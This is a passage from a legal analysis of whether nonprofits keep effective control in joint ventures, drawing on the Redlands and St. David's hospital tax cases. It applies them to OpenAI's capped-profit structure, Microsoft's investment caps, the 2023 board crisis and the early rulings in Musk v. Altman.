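Each partner appointed two of the four managing directors. The nonprofit's two had blocked SCA's proposals to move all the hospital's outpatient surgery to the centre, to offer operations that needed an overnight stay, and to begin a type of eye surgery. Thornton accepted this but thought it proved little, because the nonprofit could stop the centre from expanding but could not make it offer a service the town needed, change its prices or replace its manager. If the directors deadlocked, either partner could send most questions to three arbitrators, who had to apply California law but did not have to consider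 any charitable aim.

Thornton called the management contract a "salient indicator" that the nonprofit had surrendered effective control. Another SCA subsidiary ran the centre for 6 per cent of gross revenue. The contract lasted at least 15 years, and the manager alone could extend it for two more five-year periods. The centre could end it only for breach or insolvency, and giving notice of a breach required a majority of the managing directors, so SCA's appointees could block a notice against SCA's own subsidiary. David Crockett had signed the contract for both sides.

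The nonprofit's protections on medical quality were no stronger. A group of six doctors set medical standards, but all of them were investors in the centre and the nonprofit could not choose a majority of them. A separate agreement paid the nonprofit to check the quality of care, but it lapsed after one year and nobody appears to have tried to renew it. The nonprofit's lawyers said they first heard of the lapse in April 1998, while the case was under way. Thornton wrote that the lapse "vividly evidences" a lack of control, which seems right, because a nonprofit that was watching the centre closely would have noticed it.

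He also asked whether the nonprofit had informal influence that made up for its weak contracts, and found none. The nonprofit had almost no resources to monitor the centre, and until 1992 it owed SCA money. The centre gave no free care to poor patients, and patients on Medi-Cal, California's health programme for people on low incomes, accounted for 0.8 per cent of its procedures. The hospital had promised not to expand or promote its own outpatient surgery, and neither partner could open a rival centre within 20 miles. The hospital's outpatient operations fell by about 17 per cent between 1990 and 1995. Thornton considered these promises a valuable benefit to SCA and could not see what charitable purpose they served.

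He decided the case on all these facts together and said that no single one was crucial. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit adopted his holding on control in a very short opinion, *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001).

### St. David's: stronger powers that might not work

St. David's Health Care System had run a hospital in Austin, Texas, as a charity since the 1920s. In 1996, under financial pressure, it put all its hospitals and clinics into a partnership with HCA, a for-profit company with about 180 hospitals, which added its own Austin-area facilities. St. David's held 45.9 per cent of the partnership and half the seats on its board. An HCA subsidiary called Galen managed the hospitals. In 2000 the IRS revoked the charity's tax exemption retroactively to 1996, and St. David's sued for a refund.

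Both sides asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, which a judge may give only when no important fact is in real dispute. In *St. David's Health Care System, Inc. vs. United States of America* (2002), Chief Judge James Nowlin of the federal district court ruled for the charity. He criticized the government for considering only the vote count. "Voting strength is more than just a numbers game," he wrote, and control could come from the structure of a deal as well as from a majority. He found it hard to imagine a structure that better protected a charitable purpose. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2002) welcomed the decision as a sign that charities had more flexibility than earlier guidance had suggested.

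The government appealed, and in *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003) Judge Emilio Garza, writing for the Fifth Circuit, set the decision aside. He had no doubt that the hospitals did important charitable work, and wrote that he would have been inclined to uphold Nowlin if that had been the issue. But the law also required that the partnership not substantially serve HCA's profits, and Garza used control to decide whether it did. A court presumes that a venture serves profit if the for-profit partner has "either formal or effective control", and that it mainly serves the charitable purpose if the nonprofit keeps control.

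One reason Garza gave for caring about control was that St. David's had less bargaining power than HCA. St. David's needed the partnership for its financial survival, while HCA wanted it as a convenient way into central Austin. A charity in that position may accept most of what its partner asks for, and may give up terms that protect its mission.

He then went through the powers St. David's had kept, and the government's reasons for thinking them weak.

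The partnership agreement said the manager "shall" run the hospitals to the community benefit standard, the IRS's usual test for a charitable hospital. Among other things, the hospitals had to treat emergency patients whether or not they could pay. The government objected that the clause did not rank charity above other goals. Garza thought the wording was specific and mandatory enough, but he doubted the clause would be enforced. St. David's said it could sue if Galen broke the rule, but Garza did not expect a hospital charity to go to court over each management decision.

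The board could approve a proposal only with a majority of each partner's appointees, so St. David's could veto any proposal but, as in Redlands, could not pass one alone. The board also dealt only with large matters, such as annual budgets, the sale of substantially all the assets and the hiring of the chief executive, and had no power over smaller management decisions.

St. David's could dismiss Galen without HCA's agreement if Galen did something likely to endanger the charity's tax exemption. Garza accepted that this gave St. David's some control, but he was unsure whether it would use the power against HCA's wishes or could ensure that the next manager put charity first. Galen's contract ran until 2050 as long as HCA stayed in the partnership, and part of its fee was a percentage of revenue.

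Either partner could also remove the chief executive, and the government's best evidence concerned this power. The partnership agreement required the chief executive to report to the board each year on how much charity care the hospitals had provided. There seems to have been no report for 1996, or for any year until the IRS began its audit, and St. David's did not claim to have penalised the chief executive for this. Garza reasoned that if St. David's could not enforce a simple duty to report on charity care, it might not be able to enforce the larger duty either.

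Finally, St. David's could ask for the partnership to be dissolved. Nowlin had understood this as a remedy for any failure to meet the community benefit standard. Garza read the clause as applying only if a later change in the law put the charity's exemption at risk and a lawyer acceptable to both sides confirmed the risk. A threat to dissolve was also hard to believe, because neither partner could compete in the Austin area for two years afterward. HCA would still have had its hospitals elsewhere, but St. David's operated only in Austin and would in effect have ceased to exist.

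Garza sent the case back for trial without finding that St. David's had lost control. The documents supported its claim to control, but there were reasons to doubt it, and the court could not settle the facts from the written record alone.

The only question at trial was whether St. David's had ceded control to HCA, and on 4 March 2004 the jury decided that it had not. As Sullivan and Mack explain in *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support for 50/50 Joint Ventures* (2004), the charity had to show that it had more likely than not kept enough control to ensure the venture's charitable character. The Justice Department filed a notice to preserve its right to appeal but dropped the case in June, according to Health Law Blog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). The charity's chief executive said that losing could have cost it nearly $40 million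 in back taxes, interest and penalties.

The verdict shows that a nonprofit with half the votes can persuade a jury that it is in control. The jury gave no reasons, so it is unclear which of the nonprofit's powers persuaded them. Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture* warns that the right to appoint a chairman or remove a chief executive may not always be enough. Garza's opinion remains the more useful guide for later cases, and it supports the IRS's approach.

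### The factors that indicate effective control

Taken together, the revenue ruling and the two cases turn on six factors.

1. Appointment and removal of directors. A majority of the board is the simplest evidence of control, and a nonprofit without one has to find control elsewhere in its contracts. It also matters whom the nonprofit appoints. In the IRS's approved example they are community leaders with no business ties to the hospital. The government complained that two of St. David's appointees were doctors at the partnership's hospitals. Neither case turned on a power to remove directors, although the Fifth Circuit gave some weight to St. David's power to remove the manager.

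2. Power to initiate action as well as veto it. With a veto, a nonprofit can prevent a harmful change. It cannot correct a business that is already neglecting the purpose, or make that business do something new.

3. Control over managers. A judge will ask who employs them, how long their contract lasts, what they are paid for and who can dismiss them. A fee linked to revenue is acceptable in itself, since the IRS allowed one in its approved example, but it is more worrying when the manager belongs to the for-profit partner and has a long contract. Directors who depend on such managers for information may not know when to use their powers.

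4. A governing document that ranks purpose above profit. The IRS's approved example has an explicit ranking. The Fifth Circuit accepted a detailed, compulsory charitable duty without one. In its 2004 ruling on a university's teacher-training venture, the IRS also did without an explicit ranking, which Sullivan and Mack say for-profit partners had generally found unpalatable.

5. Enforceability. The nonprofit needs a remedy that it can afford to use. A right to sue over every decision is too slow and expensive, and nobody will take a threat seriously if carrying it out would destroy the nonprofit.

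6. Evidence of use. Judges look at whether the nonprofit has exercised its powers, and over what. A quiet record is hard to interpret. The Redlands nonprofit said that neither partner had ever invoked arbitration, and Thornton answered that the partners might have avoided conflict because their purposes were so closely aligned.

The factors have no fixed weights, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. But the fourth and fifth are best considered together, because a charitable duty is of little use if nobody can make the managers follow it.

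### Limits of the comparison

The courts in these cases decided a tax question, not whether directors had broken a charitable trust or a fiduciary duty, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's restructuring breached its mission. A nonprofit that wants a tax exemption has to prove that it qualifies, and St. David's went to trial because it had not yet shown this beyond dispute. In a suit against directors, the accuser normally has to prove the breach, and may first have to overcome the business judgment rule. A board could therefore give up enough control to lose the exemption without any director being liable.

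A nonprofit can also pass the tax test while abandoning its mission. Garza's presumption is only that a nonprofit in control will pursue some charitable purpose, which may not be its own. The Queen of Angels clinics were charitable too, and the board still lost. The presumption also helps little when the nonprofit's directors want what the investors want.

The rule that a venture's activities count as the charity's own applies to businesses taxed as partnerships, but not to corporations, which are separate taxpayers. In 2024, Aprill and colleagues cited St. David's as favourable authority for OpenAI's earlier structure, in which the nonprofit controlled a partnership through its general partner. The recapitalised company, however, is a corporation.

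In both cases the partners had equal votes, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the whole board of its company. This power would satisfy most of the first factor but would not settle the others. In *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner*, a 1979 decision that Thornton relied on, for-profit companies had no formal control over a nonprofit that ran training sessions. But they set its fees, supplied its managers and licensed the material it taught, and the Tax Court held that it was simply their instrument.

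St. David's agreement also listed specific duties that a court could check, and OpenAI's broad mission is harder to turn into such a list.

There is little other authority. A review for health lawyers, AHLA (2014), still described the IRS's guidance as limited and relied on the 1998 ruling and a few court decisions from the 1990s and early 2000s. Sullivan and Mack note that the 2004 ruling on the university left open how much control a charity needs when it has put nearly everything it has into the business.

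## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). By 2017 its founders had concluded that building AGI would cost far more than donors would give. In March 2019 the nonprofit therefore announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could offer investors a share of future profits. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company, saying that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Unlike the Redlands and St. David's nonprofits, OpenAI's nonprofit did not share votes equally with its investors, and it also bound them by contract.

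### How the 2019 structure bound investors

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and limited partners share in the profits but have little say. OpenAI's investors and employees were limited partners. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned, so the nonprofit's board controlled the business however large the investors' share became. By January 2023 investors could also put money into a newer company, OpenAI Global, LLC, which OpenAI GP managed too. Aprill and colleagues inferred from tax filings that the nonprofit's own economic interest was 50 per cent or less.

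By default, a general partner owes duties to its limited partners, who could object if it gave up their profits for a cause. Delaware law lets the partners change those duties by contract, and OpenAI did so in a purple box at the front of its investor and employee paperwork. In the text reproduced by Aprill and colleagues, the duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles, would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The partnership might never make a profit, and the general partner could spend all the cash on research without owing the limited partners anything for it. OpenAI Global's agreement added that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The IRS had approved the same explicit ranking of purpose above profit in its 1998 hospital example.

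Each investor negotiated a cap on its return in advance, and everything the company earned above all the caps, the residual, belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it expected a successful company to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, in which case most of the proceeds of AGI would go to a charity.

The nonprofit's board also had a conflict-of-interest rule. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions on payouts. At the launch the board had three employees and five outsiders, including Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors.

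Finally, the nonprofit reserved AGI for itself. Microsoft's licences covered only technology developed before AGI, and the nonprofit's board had the power to decide when the company had reached it, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. In May 2023 Altman described these safeguards to Congress and testified that the nonprofit "fully controlled" the for-profit subsidiary.

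The May 2025 letter from Not for Private Gain explains why the nonprofit's control and the mission-first duty had to work together. Attorneys general supervise a charity's directors, not a company's, but the nonprofit's board had full power to manage the company, so an attorney general could hold that board responsible for what the company did. The company's managers could not claim a conflicting duty to investors, because the company's own duty matched the charity's. The argument is sound in principle, but it depends on an attorney general who is willing to act and on terms that stay in place. OpenAI had warned in its 2019 announcement that the terms could change, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

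### Microsoft's investments and the arithmetic of the caps

Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, whose returns would be capped at $1 billion. OpenAI expected later multiples to be lower, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post.

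Microsoft was by far the largest investor. The January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, available on FindLaw, gives the terms of Microsoft's three main investments, which can be used to calculate the multiples.

| Date | Invested | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
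| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7.1 |

At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer showed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a $92 billion return on $13 billion, as GeekWire reported. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described the figure as a goal. The figure is exactly the sum of the three caps, so it was probably the most the contracts allowed and not a separate forecast. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

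The last cap was not fixed. It was to rise by 20 per cent a year starting in January 2025. If the first increase applied that month, the cap after *n* increases would be $60 billion × 1.2ⁿ:

| January of | Cap on the 2023 investment | Multiple | All three caps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $72.0 billion | 7.2 | $104.0 billion |
| 2026 | $86.4 billion | 8.6 | $118.4 billion |
| 2027 | $103.7 billion | 10.4 | $135.7 billion |
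| 2028 | $124.4 billion | 12.4 | $156.4 billion |
| 2030 | $179.2 billion | 17.9 | $211.2 billion |
| 2034 | $371.5 billion | 37.2 | $403.5 billion |

Only the first of these increases can have taken effect, because the recapitalisation of October 2025 removed Microsoft's caps. Had the caps stayed in place, the cap on the 2023 investment would have doubled in about four years, and in January 2040 it would have passed the first investors' cap of 100 times their investment.

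The increases also raised the return that a patient investor could earn under the cap. If Microsoft had waited ten years, until January 2033, and then received the maximum in one payment, a fixed cap of $60 billion would have limited its return to about 20 per cent a year. With the increases, the cap would have been about $310 billion, allowing a return of about 41 per cent a year. There is an argument for such a term in a company that promises no early profits, since a fixed cap gives investors a reason to press for quick payouts. But each increase also raised the amount that investors could receive before the nonprofit collected its residual.

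The caps in the order apply to Microsoft's return as an investor, but Microsoft also benefited from the partnership in other ways. Under the 2019 agreement it became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to the nonprofit and the company. It also got an exclusive one-year licence to sell products based on one of their models, which OpenAI could not make open source that year. The 2021 and 2023 agreements widened Microsoft's rights. Nadella listed payments for cloud services as a separate source of revenue, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Microsoft could place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialised the technology.

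In return OpenAI got supercomputers that no donor had offered to pay for. Nadella called the arrangement a risk for Microsoft, which was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". He also said that Microsoft, as a for-profit company, was responsible to its shareholders and had negotiated the best deal it could. OpenAI had designed the 2019 structure expecting investors to behave this way. Whether the structure restrained them depended on the nonprofit's bargaining power, which shrank as the business needed more computing.

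### Why Musk called the cap illusory

In a deposition, OpenAI's corporate representative testified that the partnership's profit cap was "north of $250 billion". The company had to pay out that much before it shared any residual returns with the nonprofit. If it had paid out $300 billion over its lifetime, the residual would have been less than $50 billion. At $10 billion a year, the company would have needed more than 25 years to reach the threshold.

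The threshold could also rise, because Microsoft's last cap was growing and each new investor brought a new cap. On the figures above, Microsoft's caps alone would have exceeded $250 billion by January 2032. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites reports that the nonprofit's share of profits had fallen to about 2 per cent by the end of this period, as OpenAI issued more capped interests to investors and employees.

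Musk called the cap "illusory" because it was so high that it might never limit anyone's profit. He also argued that OpenAI's public statements gave too little detail to reveal this. Altman wrote to him in March 2019 that investors understood they "should never expect a profit", and Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told him the size of the cap. When Musk learned of these steps became the main issue at the 2026 trial. Musk's side did not object to capped profits as such. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury in his opening that the early terms were capped so that investors "couldn’t make infinite profit", and that the later Microsoft deal was the "gamechanger", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When OpenAI's lawyer reminded Musk of his testimony that a capped-profit company would not break the promise to stay a nonprofit, Musk replied, "It depends on how high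 the cap is," according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

A $250 billion cap would be close to no cap at all for an ordinary technology company, but OpenAI designed the structure for AGI, which its leaders thought might produce more wealth than any company ever had. *OpenAI Moves to Complete Potentially the Largest Theft*, an essay opposing the 2025 restructuring, discusses a projection in which OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would then get less than 1 per cent and the nonprofit nearly everything. The calculation is, as the essay says, "deeply silly" as a basis for valuing the company, but it does show the purpose of the nonprofit's residual claim, which was to pay out only in the case the founders worried about, extreme success.

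"Illusory" therefore seems too strong, though the cap protected the public much less than the word "capped" suggests, because a moderately successful OpenAI would have worked for investors much like any other company. If the nonprofit's right to profits above the cap was valuable because AGI might be so profitable, the nonprofit should have received a good price for giving it up in 2025. OpenAI therefore cannot easily argue both that the cap protected the mission and that removing it cost the charity little. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury should hear the dispute, but did not decide whether the cap was illusory.

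### What left the nonprofit

In 2019 the nonprofit also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. The public announcement, however, said that the partnership employed "most of our staff", about 100 people, and that the nonprofit would govern the partnership, run educational programmes and host policy initiatives.

The transfer changed the nonprofit's position, even if the stake it received in return was worth as much as what it gave up. Before the transfer, directors who distrusted management could have relied on the charity's own staff and research. Afterwards they had little beyond legal powers over a company and a claim on its distant profits, and they depended for information on the people they were supposed to supervise. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he knew of no full-time employee at the nonprofit before March 2026, and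 of no grants, research or open-source technology from it. His evidence on this is second-hand, though Microsoft had worked closely with OpenAI for years.

In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft plans for another restructuring, to address what he called the challenges of "a nonprofit being in control of an LLC" as OpenAI became more commercial. One stated aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". The risk was that the charity could lose its tax exemption, and it grows when the business the charity controls is making investors rich. Ending the charity's control would have reduced that risk, but also removed the main thing tying the business to the mission.

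OpenAI did not carry out this part of the plan at the time. OpenAI Global's agreement kept the mission-first duty, and Altman's statement to Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit was in full control was formally true. The document is evidence of what OpenAI's management wanted well before the public proposal of December 2024, but it does not show that the nonprofit's directors had agreed to the plan. Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the document as part of the evidence from which a jury might find that Microsoft knew of the breach Musk alleged.

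### November 2023: the board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three independent directors all voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him from the board, and Brockman lost the chairmanship. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said Altman was dismissed because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job.

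This was legally straightforward. The directors controlled the general partner, the general partner ran the company, and no investor had a vote. The directors did not need Microsoft's consent, and they gave it no advance notice. They could also legally have let the company lose money, because every investor had signed an agreement accepting that.

The trial produced more evidence of their reasons. In a report for other directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). If that is right, the nonprofit's control had been weak for at least a year before anyone tested it, because the board could not supervise a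 launch it did not know about.

The staff and Microsoft reacted within days. Brockman resigned in protest. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to everyone else. At trial, Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive, worked to bring Altman back, and Emmett Shear, whom the board chose to succeed her, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary by DeepLearning.AI.

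On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and Sutskever voted in favour. He testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his change of vote "a Hail Mary". Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him, Bret Taylor as chair and Larry Summers. Microsoft got a non-voting observer.

### Two readings of the reversal

Many critics concluded that control had failed. In a letter to California's attorney general, Public Citizen described the episode as a fight between the nonprofit and the for-profit, which the for-profit won although the law required the opposite. Aprill and colleagues thought Altman was really in charge. They wrote that the employees' letter would have meant more if its signatories had not stood to gain from a company then valued at $80 billion to $90 billion. The caps did not remove that incentive, because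 they still allowed very large gains.

OpenAI's defenders can answer that the board used its control when it voted to dismiss the chief executive, then reconsidered and voted to reinstate him. Nobody overruled the directors, and no investor went to court. A director loyal only to the mission could have changed sides for the same reason Sutskever did, since a nonprofit whose company had lost all its staff would have had little influence over how AGI arrived. The business judgment rule protects that kind of decision.

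The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted "within its broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary also says the directors moved too quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

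The finding on discretion supports the claim that the nonprofit had the legal power it was supposed to have. The finding on safety also matters, because if the dispute was only about trust, reinstating Altman did not put profit ahead of safety. But that finding is less secure, because Sutskever's report mentioned safe AGI and the investigators reported to a committee of two directors, Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Whatever the dispute was first about, a nonprofit board that cannot get candid answers from its chief executive cannot check whether the company is following the mission.

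The critics' reading seems closer to what happened. The directors changed their minds because carrying on would have destroyed what they controlled. For a similar reason, the Fifth Circuit had doubted St. David's power to dissolve its partnership. But the threat was so effective partly because the nonprofit had already moved its staff into the company, given them a financial interest in its growth, and licensed its technology to a partner that owned the computers. Nadella boasted in 2023 that besides the people, "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything" (Gulf News, *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*). Better preparation might have helped the directors, who gave employees almost no explanation and had no successor ready who would defend their decision.

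The choice of new directors is also evidence about control. Altman and other insiders asked Nadella about possible candidates. He objected to two, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. She joined the board in March 2024, when Altman returned to it. The board was free to ignore Nadella, as he said, because Microsoft had no right to appoint directors. But directors who are meant to put the mission ahead of investors' returns are in a weaker position to do so if the largest investor helped choose them.

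OpenAI still says that the nonprofit has "always" governed and controlled the for-profit company. The jurors in Musk's suit heard testimony about these events from Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Nadella, but they did not have to decide who had really been in control. They found only that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's restructuring breached the mission.

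## The first restructuring plan and the injunction ruling of March 2025

The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 alarmed OpenAI's investors as well as its staff. *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the investors told Altman they did not want a nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk again. In October 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, at a valuation of $157 billion. They could ask for that money back if OpenAI had not restructured within two years, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and business.

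### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. The capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the capped-profit company for shares in the PBC, at a value supported by independent financial advisers. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own leaders and staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

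Giving the PBC control of the business would have ended the nonprofit's control, although the announcement did not state this explicitly. SiliconANGLE (2025) later described the plan as ending the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain described the result as a typical PBC beside an entirely separate nonprofit, whose philanthropy had no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for the plan. The first was that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The second was that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. OpenAI had deliberately put the mission ahead of investors in its 2019 structure, but by December 2024 it was describing that protection as an obstacle.

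OpenAI also argued in the announcement that the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the company, and that owning valuable shares could make it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. This argument works only if the nonprofit exists to fund public benefits rather than to steer how AGI arrives.

### What Musk asked the judge to stop

Musk had first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court in August. By November the suit had 26 claims. Musk's AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who worked for him, had joined as plaintiffs, and Microsoft was among the defendants.

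Shortly before OpenAI published its plan, the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, the kind of order that had halted the Hershey sale. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 4 March 2025 in a 16-page ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

Three of the four requests failed for reasons that had little to do with the mission:

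- The plaintiffs wanted to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from discouraging investors from funding rivals. The judge held that Musk personally had no standing to make this claim. xAI's main evidence was three news articles, and xAI had itself raised more than $11 billion.
- They wanted to bar links between the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI. The two people they complained about had left OpenAI's boardroom before the plaintiffs made the claim.
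- They wanted to stop OpenAI from doing business with companies in which any defendant had a material financial interest. California allows only certain people to sue over such deals, including a charity's current members, directors and officers, and Musk and Zilis no longer qualified.

Musk's remaining request was to stop OpenAI from taking any step towards converting the nonprofit into a for-profit enterprise, or from transferring its material assets. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that the conversion would breach it.

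### The test for a preliminary injunction

Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 decision of the US Supreme Court, a plaintiff must establish four things:

1. The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning on the underlying legal claim.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of equities, meaning fairness between the two sides, favours the plaintiff.
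4. An injunction is in the public interest.

Federal courts in California also follow the Ninth Circuit's "sliding scale", under which a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on another. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favour, irreparable harm is likely, and the injunction is in the public interest. At a minimum, the plaintiff must show a fair chance of success or questions serious enough to require litigation.

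This test is harder to meet than the one in the Hershey sale, where the Pennsylvania judge required the attorney general only to raise substantial legal questions. But a plaintiff with an even chance of winning may still meet it.

### How much Musk gave

The best figure for Musk's gifts is about $38 million, from Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order, available on FindLaw. He gave $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, or roughly five quarterly payments. He had given about $28 million of the total when he resigned from the board in February 2018, and he gave just under $10 million after that, all for the office.

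Other accounts give higher totals. The March 2025 ruling refers to "$44+ million" and calls the donations undisputed. Musk's amended complaint of May 2025 put them at nearly $45 million, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025). OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that it had raised $137 million in cash and that less than a third of it (under $46 million) came from Musk, which is consistent with either figure.

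Neither ruling explains the gap. The higher figure comes from Musk's complaint, and the lower one from evidence the parties exchanged later. The higher figure may include gifts other than money, since OpenAI dealt with his "noncash contributions" separately when it asked for judgment without a trial in October 2025. The difference could affect how much Musk might recover, but it hardly affects whether his gifts created a trust.

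### What the founders wrote to each other

Musk and OpenAI never signed a contract or a gift agreement. Musk relied instead on emails to show that he donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers listed the emails without saying whether each one supported or weakened his claim. The last column below is this report's assessment of how strongly each one supports it.

| Date | Exchange | Support for a condition |
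|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman sends plans that include a nonprofit "for the good of the world"; Musk replies "Agree on all" | Some: they agreed on a nonprofit before Musk gave money, but set no terms |
| February 2016 | Musk, worried about Google's DeepMind, writes that "whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me" | Little: he sounds flexible about means |
| March 2016 | Brockman describes altruistic aims; Musk replies "Sounds good" | Some: they agreed on aims but did not discuss legal form |
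| April 2016 | Musk writes that the founders created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI | Some: it states a public purpose |
| August 2017 | Zilis passes on a corporate structure proposed by Altman and Brockman; Musk tells her to encourage them "to go start a company" | Moderate: he objects to a change |
| September 2017 | Musk tells the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and says he will stop funding them without a firm commitment; Altman replies that he remains "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" | Strong, but late |

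The September 2017 exchange comes closest to an express condition on Musk's gifts. Musk demanded a commitment in return for money, and Altman reassured him. Brockman also told Musk through Zilis that he would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. But OpenAI's lawyers later pointed out that Musk had already given most of the money by then. The assurances could have induced his later rent payments, but they are only indirect evidence of what everyone already understood when he made the earlier gifts.

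Musk also submitted his X posts from 2023 and 2024 in which he accused OpenAI of betraying its origins. These posts are weak evidence of terms agreed years earlier.

In December 2024 OpenAI published its own evidence, messages intended to show that Musk had at first supported a for-profit OpenAI and had left after failing to get a majority of the shares and full control, The News International reported. He had also proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". The Tesla proposal is some evidence that Musk did not believe he had legally bound the organisation to stay a nonprofit, although a donor can suggest changing the terms of a gift without giving them up.

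Gonzalez Rogers did not yet have Brockman's private notes from 2017. Musk's lawyers obtained them later, and they became important in her January 2026 ruling.

### Why the existence of a trust was a "toss-up"

If a gift might be either a trust or a conditional gift, which the donor can take back if the recipient breaks the condition, California courts prefer to treat it as a trust. This rule helped Musk because it meant he did not need a document stating that OpenAI would forfeit the money. He still had to show that he meant to create a trust.

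The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had sought Musk's money on these terms. The emails described altruistic motives, and Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk when he seemed upset. She called the emails "highly suggestive" but found them insufficient to meet the high burden for a preliminary injunction. There was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his likelihood of success "a toss-up".

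### The other three factors

Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the remaining factors were "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". She discussed each one on the assumption that a trust existed.

If it did, preventing a breach would serve the public interest. As her reason, she quoted the 2015 statement of purpose in OpenAI's founding documents, under which it existed "exclusively" for charitable or educational purposes and not for anyone's private gain. She wrote that an injunction would benefit the public to the extent that a transfer to a for-profit structure put those purposes at risk. She did not mention the broader wording of 2020.

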